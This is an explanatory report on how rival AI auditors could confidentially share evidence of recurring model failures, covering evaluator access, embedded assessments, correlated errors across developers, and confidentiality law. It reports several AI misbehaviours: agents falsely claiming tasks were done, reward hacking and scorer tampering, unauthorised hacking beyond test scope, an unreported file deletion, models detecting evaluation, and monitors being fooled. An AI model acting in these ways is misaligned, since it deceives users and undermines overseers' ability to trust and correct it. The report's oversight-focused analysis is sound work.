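# How competing AI auditors could confidentially share evidence of recurring model failures

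## What do AI auditors do, and what could they share?

An AI auditor is an outside organization that tests or reviews the systems and practices of a company that develops or uses artificial intelligence (AI). Many prefer to be called evaluators or assessors. The company being examined is the auditor's client, whether or not it pays. Auditors see information that clients keep from their rivals, so they work under confidentiality terms. An auditor who finds a strange failure in one company's model may therefore not be free to ask another company's auditor whether it has seen the same thing. As a result, a failure common to much of the industry can look like an isolated problem to everyone who finds it.

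Airlines, drug regulators and corporate security teams faced versions of this problem long ago and set up shared pools of reports. As of early December 2026, AI auditors appear to have no standing arrangement for sharing reports. Whether they could build one without exposing a client depends first on what they know, which depends on what their clients let them see.

### The work and the organizations

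In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a full audit of a "frontier" developer, one whose models are no more than a year behind the best. An outside auditor with deep access to non-public information checks the developer's claims about safety and security, and measures its systems and practices against the relevant standards. According to the paper, however, most outside assessments still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

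An audit often starts from a claim, such as that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone develop a biological weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, outsiders can then check the developer's own tests, either by re-running some of them or by confirming that they measure what they are supposed to measure. They can also apply their own methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards, or contribute expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum adds that models sometimes react surprisingly to small changes in a prompt, and that their outputs vary from run to run. This is one reason a lone auditor might dismiss a real failure as noise.

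The best-known auditors are small specialist groups. METR, a nonprofit, studies how far models can act on their own and how well developers monitor them. Transluce, also a nonprofit, studies model behavior such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. SecureBio tests models' abilities in biology. Larger commercial firms, including the consultancy Accenture, have begun to enter the field. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* lists both, along with METR and Apollo, as lacking the time and access they need.

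Many of these organizations can test the same model. In questionnaire answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo, a firm called Pattern Labs and both government institutes as outside testers. Even so, the Forum says few organizations can do rigorous and secure work of this kind. A small field would make a pool easy to convene, but it would also make contributors and their clients easy to guess.

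### From a public model to a desk inside the company

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people often group together as "access": the model, information about the model, and time.

An auditor with black-box access sends the model queries and reads its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system and lets the auditor train the model further. The information auditors receive ranges from almost nothing to training data, internal test results and details of the safeguards. Their time with a model before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo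 and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The version of the model an auditor gets also matters. SecureBio asks for snapshots without safety filters, to see what the model could do if someone got around the filters. OpenAI reports in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4.

In all of this work, the auditor is outside the developer and usually examines a nearly finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. Its reasons are that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, that many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and that models increasingly detect when they are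 being tested. It proposes embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes this as employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents.

### The embedded evaluators of fall 2026

The idea went from proposal to practice in about two months. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators, and on September 12 Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do likewise. On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, which now has more than 100 signatories. The letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to calls for embedding from Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and sets five conditions for making such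 evaluations credible:

- Evaluators are independent of the company and keep editorial control.
- Companies host several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and terms, with narrow non-disclosure agreements and only time-limited redaction.
- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings.
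- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The letter cites AEF-1, a standard for the terms of outside evaluations, as an example of how to set such conditions in writing. None of the five calls for a channel between evaluators at rival companies.

Anthropic acted first. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), also published on September 18, says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*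 (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication.

In an older engagement, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic held a veto over the review, though it redacted nothing.

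OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements for four assessors, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Fuller terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI at length.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | What it gets to see | Source |
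|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models and training checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), training data, monitoring records, researchers | Apollo Research; Mowshowitz |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through analysis of the model's internals | A place for its researchers inside OpenAI, whose own staff are the main audience for the findings | Mowshowitz |
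| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; past transcripts | Transluce |

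This is much more access than outsiders had before, but less than Altman pledged. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it is not allowed to publish anything about internal-only models. In early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

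METR now has agreements with both companies, and it had already examined models from several developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each developer, the participants approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then published one report covering them all. An auditor with several clients can therefore sometimes notice a recurring failure without pooling evidence with other auditors. But an auditor with one client sees only that company's models, and clients of an auditor with several have a different worry. Charnock and colleagues explain that someone who reviews several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

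### One anomaly, three auditors

An anomaly is model behavior, found during an audit, that differs from what the developer intended or claimed, whether or not it caused harm. An anomaly is recurring if the same kind is found at two or more clients.

In a hypothetical case, Auditor A works inside a developer and is testing its new model. Auditor B examines a hospital group whose chatbot books appointments, and Auditor C examines an insurer whose AI agent files claims. All three find that a tool the model relies on occasionally times out, and the model then tells the user that the job is done, even though no appointment was booked or claim filed. Each auditor writes up the failure, the client adds a line of instructions to its system, and the auditor closes the file.

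If the three auditors could talk to each other, what they learned would depend on the cause of the failure. If the hospital group and the insurer both run the model that A is testing, all three have found the same fault in one product. The developer can fix it for everyone, and its other customers probably have the problem too. The severity may vary, because customers attach their own tools and fine-tune the model for their own field. The UK AISI lists these changes among the reasons to test a system again.

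The three systems might instead run on models from three different developers and all fail in the same way. The most likely cause would be something in how the whole industry trains models, such as rewarding answers that sound finished. No single company can fix this pattern, which is also the hardest to see from inside any one company and arguably the most important for safety.

A shared component or dataset could also be the cause. Suppose all three products use the same free software library to pass results from tools to the model, and the library drops the time-out message, so the models get no indication that anything went wrong. Or suppose the developers all trained their models on the same public dataset, in which every tool call succeeds. The fix would then be up to whoever maintains the library or dataset, who may not be a client of any of the auditors.

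To tell these cases apart, the auditors need to know which model, version and components each client uses. These details are also the most likely to identify the client.

### What each auditor could hand over

Each of the three could contribute any of the following, from the least revealing to the most.

1. *A bare count.* Each auditor reports one serious anomaly this quarter, and the pool holds the number three. Nobody can tell whether that is one problem or three. The exposure is slight, though not zero: if the public knows of only one client for an auditor, its count points to that client.

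2. *A category.* All three file under "false report of a completed action". Now there is a hint of recurrence, provided that they use the same categories. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the lack of technical standards already makes assessors' results hard to compare. A category also lumps unlike things together. A model that bluffs and a model that never received the error message would both land in this one.

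3. *A description.* "After a tool times out, the model reports success, in about 4 runs of 100, mostly when the user has asked twice." Another auditor would recognize that at once. But a description detailed enough to recognize may mention appointments or name a library, and a rival that works out the client learns where its product is weak.

4. *A test that reproduces it.* Auditor A sends a short script that fakes a tool, forces a time-out and checks the model's reply. B and C run it on their own clients' systems and can measure how often each one fails. They can also keep the library and swap the model, then do the reverse, which goes a long way toward finding the cause. The price is that anyone who holds the script can set off the failure until the client fixes it. The auditor has something to lose as well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for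 effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to keep some test sets private, since a test tells you little once developers can train on it.

5. *Full logs.* These are the complete transcripts, with the client's hidden instructions, the model's raw reasoning and everything the tools returned. With them, other auditors can look for causes that the first one missed, or discover that the "same" failure has two origins. The logs may also contain patients' details, the design of the product and traces of an unreleased model. A store of them would attract thieves. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026, for public models, and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

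Items further down this list are more useful to share, but they also expose more confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ..." This example involves only one client and concerns the pace of research rather than a failing model, but developers would worry more about helping competitors if those competitors' auditors could read the shared evidence.

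Some evidence can be made less identifying without becoming much less useful. Auditor A could rewrite the time-out script around a made-up booking system, which would remove most of what identifies a client and leave the test about as useful as before. A reproducing test may therefore offer the best trade-off on the list between usefulness and confidentiality, at least for anomalies that still appear after such a rewrite. Some will no longer appear, because they depend on the details that the auditor has to remove.

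Four mechanisms could help auditors share this information. In a membership sharing center, auditors join a body with common rules and exchange findings within it, as companies in many sectors already do with information about cyberattacks. With a de-identified database, auditors send reports to a trusted third party, which removes or blurs details that could identify a client before anyone else reads the reports. Cryptographic matching lets auditors compare encrypted findings and learn only which ones they have in common. A legal safe harbor is a rule that shields auditors from liability for sharing if they meet set conditions. It doesn't transmit information, but auditors may be unwilling to risk using the other three mechanisms without it.

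## Do the same failures recur across companies' models?

Research suggests that models from different developers make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Without such overlap, auditors would gain little from any of these mechanisms. But most of the research concerns wrong answers to test questions, which anyone can collect. There is less evidence on the kinds of behavior auditors look for.

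At least one serious anomaly has already recurred. In recent incidents, models asked only to complete a cybersecurity test hacked systems without authorization, sometimes attacking real targets outside the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites cases from AISI itself, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Auditors could see this pattern without pooling evidence because each case became public.

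### Wrong answers in common

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used data from two public leaderboards. One had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer. This happened 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random.

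Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. Some wrong answers would tempt almost anyone, so we'd expect models to agree more often than if they picked at random, but that can't explain a match that close.

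Newer models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The three count as only 1.4 independent judges under the paper's formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. However, each judge was wrong on only about 30 pairs, so a few mistakes in the answer key could inflate the correlation by counting the judges' correct answers as shared errors.

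In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. About 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance, probably in part because some tests are harder for all models. Stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones, which is the opposite of what Kim and Hossain and their colleagues found. The studies measured overlap differently and used different models, so it isn't clear which result would hold for the agents that auditors examine.

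When Nogueira and colleagues read the faulty programs by hand, they also found that different-looking failures often had the same underlying fault. Auditors who compared only symptoms would miss these matches.

How closely two companies' models agree also depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.74 between older Claude and Gemini models on 568 forecasting questions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between Claude and Gemini on 62 other tasks was 0.12, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. Models from the same family don't always make the most similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

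### When the test is at fault

A flawed test can make several good models appear to share a fault. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave the flagship models of six companies 41 questions about a large folder of synthetic financial documents. The correlation between companies was 0.43. Of the questions that at least one model missed, 47% were missed by most of the six.

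Sánchez then audited the grading software and found that it often rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Under a provisional regrading, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the share of joint failures to 14%. Sánchez treats both pairs of numbers only as evidence that failures are positively correlated, not as the true size of the effect. The study can support little more than that, because it had only 41 questions and two were defective.

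A bad test can also create a false difference between companies. One of Sánchez's answer keys required a detail that the question didn't ask for. Three companies' models happened to include it in some of their answers and got credit, while the other three companies' models scored zero.

Auditors' own software can cause similar trouble. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, checked their tools on two small models and five safety benchmarks. One program for extracting answers could read only 44% of a model's replies and marked the rest wrong. Another bug, which they introduced while fixing an earlier one, made models look completely unaffected by changes in wording. Three auditors using the same faulty program could report the same anomaly at three clients whose models had nothing wrong with them.

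Agents sometimes solve a task with information that the testers never meant them to have, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls "solution contamination". If a test exposes its answers in this way, agents from several companies might well find them.

Another risk is that auditors often use AI graders to read long transcripts, the same kind of judging role in which Hossain and colleagues measured errors. Auditors who chose graders from different companies might still flag the same harmless behavior or overlook the same harmful one.

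A pool would therefore need to record which test and grader produced each finding, and someone would have to try to reproduce important findings with other tests and graders. When the test is public, these details reveal little about the client, so auditors could share them with little risk to confidentiality.

### What one tester can see

Some organizations already compare many companies' models by running the same tests on all of them. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat on some of the institute's cybersecurity tasks without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked machines that were not part of the task, and some probed the scoring software. Whether this counts as one recurring anomaly or several depends on how narrowly auditors define an anomaly. Auditors who shared only the category "cheating" would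 find it everywhere and learn very little.

The security company Gray Swan published a larger comparison on December 1, 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent meant to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team still needed, and it never reported the deletion.

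Gray Swan has run this benchmark on 20 models, and all of them cheated at least occasionally. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so rates can differ nearly as much between two models from one company as between companies.

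These rates are easier to compare than findings from separate audits because every model faced the same private tests. For released models and known kinds of cheating, one tester can therefore do much of what a pool would do. A pool would have to add evidence about anomalies that no test author thought of, models that companies use only internally, and failures that depend on a customer's own tools and instructions. It could also help identify causes, since an average over 25 scenarios doesn't show why models cheat, or even whether two models cheat in the same scenarios.

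METR's collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is closer to what a pool might hold, since it consists of individual cases, 18 of them from METR's own capability evaluations. But it leaves out some of the cheating attempts that METR found, so readers can't calculate a rate from it. For a pool to support rates, auditors would also need to report engagements in which they looked for an anomaly and didn't find it.

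### Why models might fail alike

Researchers have proposed several causes, and each should leave different traces in audit findings.

| Possible cause | What auditors would find | How they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping training data | The same specific error, such as one false fact or one bad coding habit, in otherwise different models | Search the training data for the source |
| A common base model, or one model trained on another's outputs | Two models that share many unrelated quirks | Compare release dates and the models' known origins |
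| Similar training methods | The same strategy in many kinds of task, with details that vary by model | Test saved checkpoints to see whether the behavior grows during training |
| A shared software component | Failures in products that use the component, perhaps starting after an update | Replace the component and keep the model |
| Contact with other agents | A model that behaves well alone and badly in a client's system | Repeat the test without the other agents' work |

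*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points to overlapping public data, common base models, and shared test suites. A weakness that those suites miss could survive at every company. The near-identical match between the Google and Writer models is consistent with a common origin but doesn't prove one.

Training methods are the main suspected cause of cheating. Developers rely on reinforcement learning, which may teach a model to get the reward without doing the work. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. The evidence that training methods cause shared errors of judgment is weaker. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a short round of reinforcement learning, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The experiment was far too small to rule out an effect at the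 scale of a leading developer.

Contact between agents has the most direct experimental support. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents could not see teammates' work, 33% cheated in the first round. When they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one tested it alone and the other in a team.

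### How many engagements it takes

Suppose an anomaly has a probability p = 0.1 of appearing in each engagement, independently of the others. The probability of seeing it at least twice in n engagements is 1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1). The two subtracted terms are the probabilities of never seeing it and of seeing it exactly once. An auditor with 5 engagements has an 8% chance of seeing the anomaly at least twice (1 − 0.59 − 0.33), while auditors who pool 30 engagements have an 82% chance (1 − 0.04 − 0.14).

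The gap narrows somewhat if the 30 engagements belong to six auditors with 5 each, because there is then a 40% chance that at least one auditor will see the anomaly at least twice without any pooling. For rare anomalies, 30 engagements are too few. If an anomaly appears in one engagement in a hundred, there is only a 4% chance that it will appear at least twice in the pooled engagements.

The one-in-ten rate is an illustration. It combines the chance that a client's model has the fault with the chance that the auditor notices and reports it. The calculation assumes that auditors recognize the same anomaly under different descriptions, and that each engagement covers a different client's model. Several auditors often examine the same model, so five reports may all describe a single fault in one model.

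Independence is the least realistic assumption, because any shared cause makes engagements correlated, meaning that if one client has the anomaly, others are more likely to have it too. In the table, the average rate stays at one in ten and only the correlation changes. In the middle row, anomaly rates vary, following a beta distribution, and the correlation is close to the lower of Sánchez's two figures.

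| Correlation between engagements | Seen at least twice in 5 | Seen at least twice in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 46% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.2, the pool misses more anomalies altogether, but those that recur are easier to notice because they appear about six times on average, compared with three and a half times if clients' anomalies were independent. With a correlation of 1, either every client has the anomaly or none does, so an auditor with two clients would do as well as the whole pool. An auditor with one client would still need to hear from other auditors.

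Seeing a failure twice doesn't establish a common cause. If 100 unrelated anomalies each had a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any engagement, about 82 of them would appear at least twice in a pool of 30 engagements by coincidence. Drug regulators face the same difficulty and use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether reports link a problem to one product more often than to others in the same database. To use this method, auditors would have to record which model each report concerns, which could identify the client.

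## What does confidentiality stop an auditor from saying?

An auditor may have to keep a client's information confidential under a nondisclosure agreement, trade-secret law, professional rules, and privacy law. The agreement is usually the biggest obstacle to pooling evidence. It tends to cover information that the other three would let the auditor share, such as a general description of a failure. It is also the easiest to remove, because the client only has to agree to different terms.

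### What the contract forbids

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. Under these terms, confidential information includes anything the tester sees about OpenAI's business, products, customers, technology or research. It also includes the tester's own work product, the terms of the agreement, unreleased models and their outputs, and anything the tester discovers by using those models.

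Suppose Auditor A, from the earlier example of the model that reports success after a tool times out, had signed these terms. A could not give the pool its logs, and it could not describe the failure either, because the description is work product. It is less clear whether A could share a bare count, such as "one serious anomaly this quarter." The count comes from the same work, but if A has ten clients, it would reveal little about any of them. A cautious lawyer would probably still advise against sending it. The excerpts don't list the audit's existence as confidential, though the definition is broad enough that it might be. OpenAI often names its testers, and information already in the public domain is exempt.

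The terms also allow A to use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. Read strictly, that would stop A from using what it saw at OpenAI as a reason to add a time-out test to its next audit of another developer. So even an auditor with several clients may not be free to check whether an anomaly at one recurs at the others.

There are some ways out, but none suits a pool very well:

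- *Approval.* OpenAI can approve a disclosure in writing. A would need to ask each time.
- *Expiry.* One excerpt ends the duty after two years, except for trade secrets. Developers replace their models much faster than that.
- *Release of the model.* The same excerpt exempts noncommercial research publications to the extent that the results come from a generally available version. A could repeat its test after release and publish, if the anomaly was still there.
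- *Another source.* Information that A rightfully receives from a third party is exempt, but only if the third party attaches no restrictions. A pool would almost certainly attach some.
- *Legal compulsion.* A may obey a law or court order, after trying to limit what it has to disclose.

The excerpts contain no exception for warning another company's auditor about a danger.

A client that objects to a disclosure could sue for breach of contract or hire a different auditor next time. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that an evaluator's hope of future access can influence its current work, and that the AEF-1 standard has no remedy for this. The same hope could make auditors reluctant to disclose anything that an ambiguous contract might forbid.

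### When a failure is a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business and technical information if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The EU's trade secrets directive, also from 2016, has a very similar definition. An auditor that obtained the information honestly can still break these laws by disclosing it in breach of a duty of secrecy. Courts can order the auditor to stop and to pay damages. If the breach was willful and malicious, a US court can award additional damages of up to twice the original amount.

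A raw log will often contain trade secrets, such as the client's hidden instructions or traces of how it trained the model. A general description of a failure is harder to classify. The failure is hardly secret if any patient can see the hospital's chatbot confirm an appointment it never booked. The client has a stronger claim to secrecy if the model is unreleased, or if the description reveals that a particular training method backfired. Knowledge of what doesn't work can be a trade secret in the US, since it saves rivals from making the same expensive mistake. A count of failures would almost never qualify. The fact that an audit took place wouldn't either, unless it revealed something like a launch date.

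Both laws let outsiders study a product they have lawfully acquired, unless a valid agreement forbids it. Failures that ordinary users can trigger are therefore the safest for auditors to share, but they are also the ones outsiders could find without a pool.

The exceptions for reporting wrongdoing are narrow. The US act protects an individual who tells a government official or a lawyer, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law, solely to report or investigate it. Another auditor is neither an official nor a lawyer, and a model's misreporting of a time-out may not be illegal. The EU exception extends to misconduct and wrongdoing and doesn't require going to an official, but the person must have acted to protect the general public interest. It might cover disclosing that a developer knew about a dangerous fault and hid it, but probably not disclosing an ordinary bug. Both exceptions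 concern trade-secret claims, so a client might still be able to sue for breach of contract.

### Professional rules and personal data

Accountants and lawyers can lose their licenses for breaching client confidentiality. AI auditing has no license, so unless auditors also belong to a regulated profession, they have only the professional rules they choose to adopt.

An auditor's confidentiality rules can be strict. METR (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved have access to information about unreleased models, including which developer METR is working with, and they refer to each model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". METR warns staff that even confirming that it lacks access to something can reveal information. It also discourages sweeping remarks outside official communications, such as saying that no lab has a model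 anywhere near able to do a certain task. A listener who knows which labs METR works with could learn something from such a remark. Counts and general descriptions can reveal information in the same way.

METR's precautions make recurring anomalies harder to find. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see what the model wrote. Two METR teams could therefore see the same odd behavior in two developers' models without either knowing that the other had seen it, unless someone had permission to compare their notes.

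Privacy law matters mainly for logs. If Auditor B's transcripts from the hospital chatbot include patients' names and symptoms, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives them extra protection as health data. B would normally hold them on the hospital's behalf and could use them only as the hospital instructed. Sending them to a pool would be a new purpose that needed its own legal basis. In the US, the health privacy law HIPAA would similarly limit B to the uses that the law and its contract with the hospital permit. Even if the hospital agreed to share its own confidential information, it couldn't waive its patients' rights.

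Neither law applies to information that no longer relates to an identifiable person. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that coded data may be personal for the organization that holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. A well-designed pool could benefit from that ruling, although removing patients' names does not hide the hospital's identity.

The table compares the four duties, with the accountants' rule, which a later part of this section describes, standing in for professional rules.

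| Does the duty cover... | A raw log? | A general description? | A count? | The fact of the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nondisclosure agreement (OpenAI's excerpts) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, unless already public |
| Trade-secret law | Often | Sometimes | Almost never | Rarely |
| Accountants' professional rule | Yes | Yes, if it points to the client | Only if it points to the client | Usually not |
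| Privacy law | Yes, if it contains personal data | Not if nobody is identifiable | No | No |

### What AI evaluators' terms allow now

The terms evaluators have published mostly concern what they can tell the public. According to its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had the final say in 2025 over which of an evaluator's findings went into its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models. Newer terms more often let the developer remove confidential details while the evaluator keeps control of the conclusions.

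The main standard is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. One of its headings is the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, says it applies that part by withholding or blurring material that is dangerous, such as details that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that is protected intellectual property. Developers see each report before publication and can mark confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but they have no authority to hide poor performance or unfavorable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

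A rule like this could work for a pool, but it would probably let auditors share more symptoms than causes, and they most need to compare causes. The developer couldn't remove a finding such as "the model reports success after 4% of time-outs", because it is about performance. But the explanation that this happens "because the training reward favored finished-sounding answers" describes how the developer trains models, so it might well count as business information.

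SecureBio also keeps some of its own test questions entirely private and gives developers only summary statistics. A pool would have to protect its contributors' tests as well as their clients' models.

The embedded assessments of fall 2026 have broadly similar terms. Anthropic explains in its October announcement that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment of how AI is speeding up its research. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

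OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell the public if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted version. If OpenAI and Transluce disagree about a redaction, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to that committee.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that when employees who aren't on a pre-approved list contact the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. *OpenAI sets out what safety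 assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

None of the published terms appears to let an evaluator share findings with auditors at other companies, but government evaluators have considered sharing more widely. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes between the public, developers who need detailed findings to fix their systems, and trusted bodies such as governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies. Evaluators could securely send trusted bodies sensitive material withheld from the public, including ways to get around a model's safeguards. A hub, meaning a trusted third party that receives contributions and controls who sees them, would fit among these trusted bodies. But the guidance deals more with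 safety than with trade secrets, so an auditor would still need its client's permission.

### How METR combined four companies' secrets

The developers in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR drew on public documents, its own tests and incidents that the companies had reported to it privately.

The private reports and the companies' right to approve non-public evidence helped keep each company's information separate. Many of the main conclusions also describe the companies as a group. METR concluded, for example, that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, and that companies' monitoring systems varied in quality. It scored incidents on one scale for how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted and another for how much it did to avoid detection.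 Scales like these let people compare incidents at different companies without seeing the underlying logs.

METR did not hide every company's identity. It disclosed that one of its researchers had worked inside Anthropic for weeks and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The disclosure was useful, but Anthropic presumably would not have wanted it published without its agreement.

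The report is the best evidence so far that rival developers will let someone combine their confidential information. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped the auditor negotiate the terms, calls the report the first independent, cross-industry assessment of its kind. But the developers trusted a single auditor and could review the output. In a pool, each company would also have to trust auditors it had not chosen, some of whom work for its rivals.

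### How financial auditors handle the same conflict

Financial auditors have worked under confidentiality rules for decades. The code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) forbids members in public practice to disclose confidential client information without the client's specific consent. It makes exceptions for valid subpoenas, legal requirements, disciplinary investigations and reviews of the accountant's own practice. US securities law also requires an auditor who finds a serious illegal act at a public company to tell the board if management does nothing about it, and to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission if the board does not.

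Two of the AICPA's interpretations of the rule are especially relevant to AI. The first usually lets accountants name their clients, but not if the name itself would reveal confidential information. For example, if an accountant handles only bankruptcies, naming a client suggests that the client is in financial trouble. Similarly, if an AI auditor investigates only serious incidents, naming a client would suggest that the client had had one.

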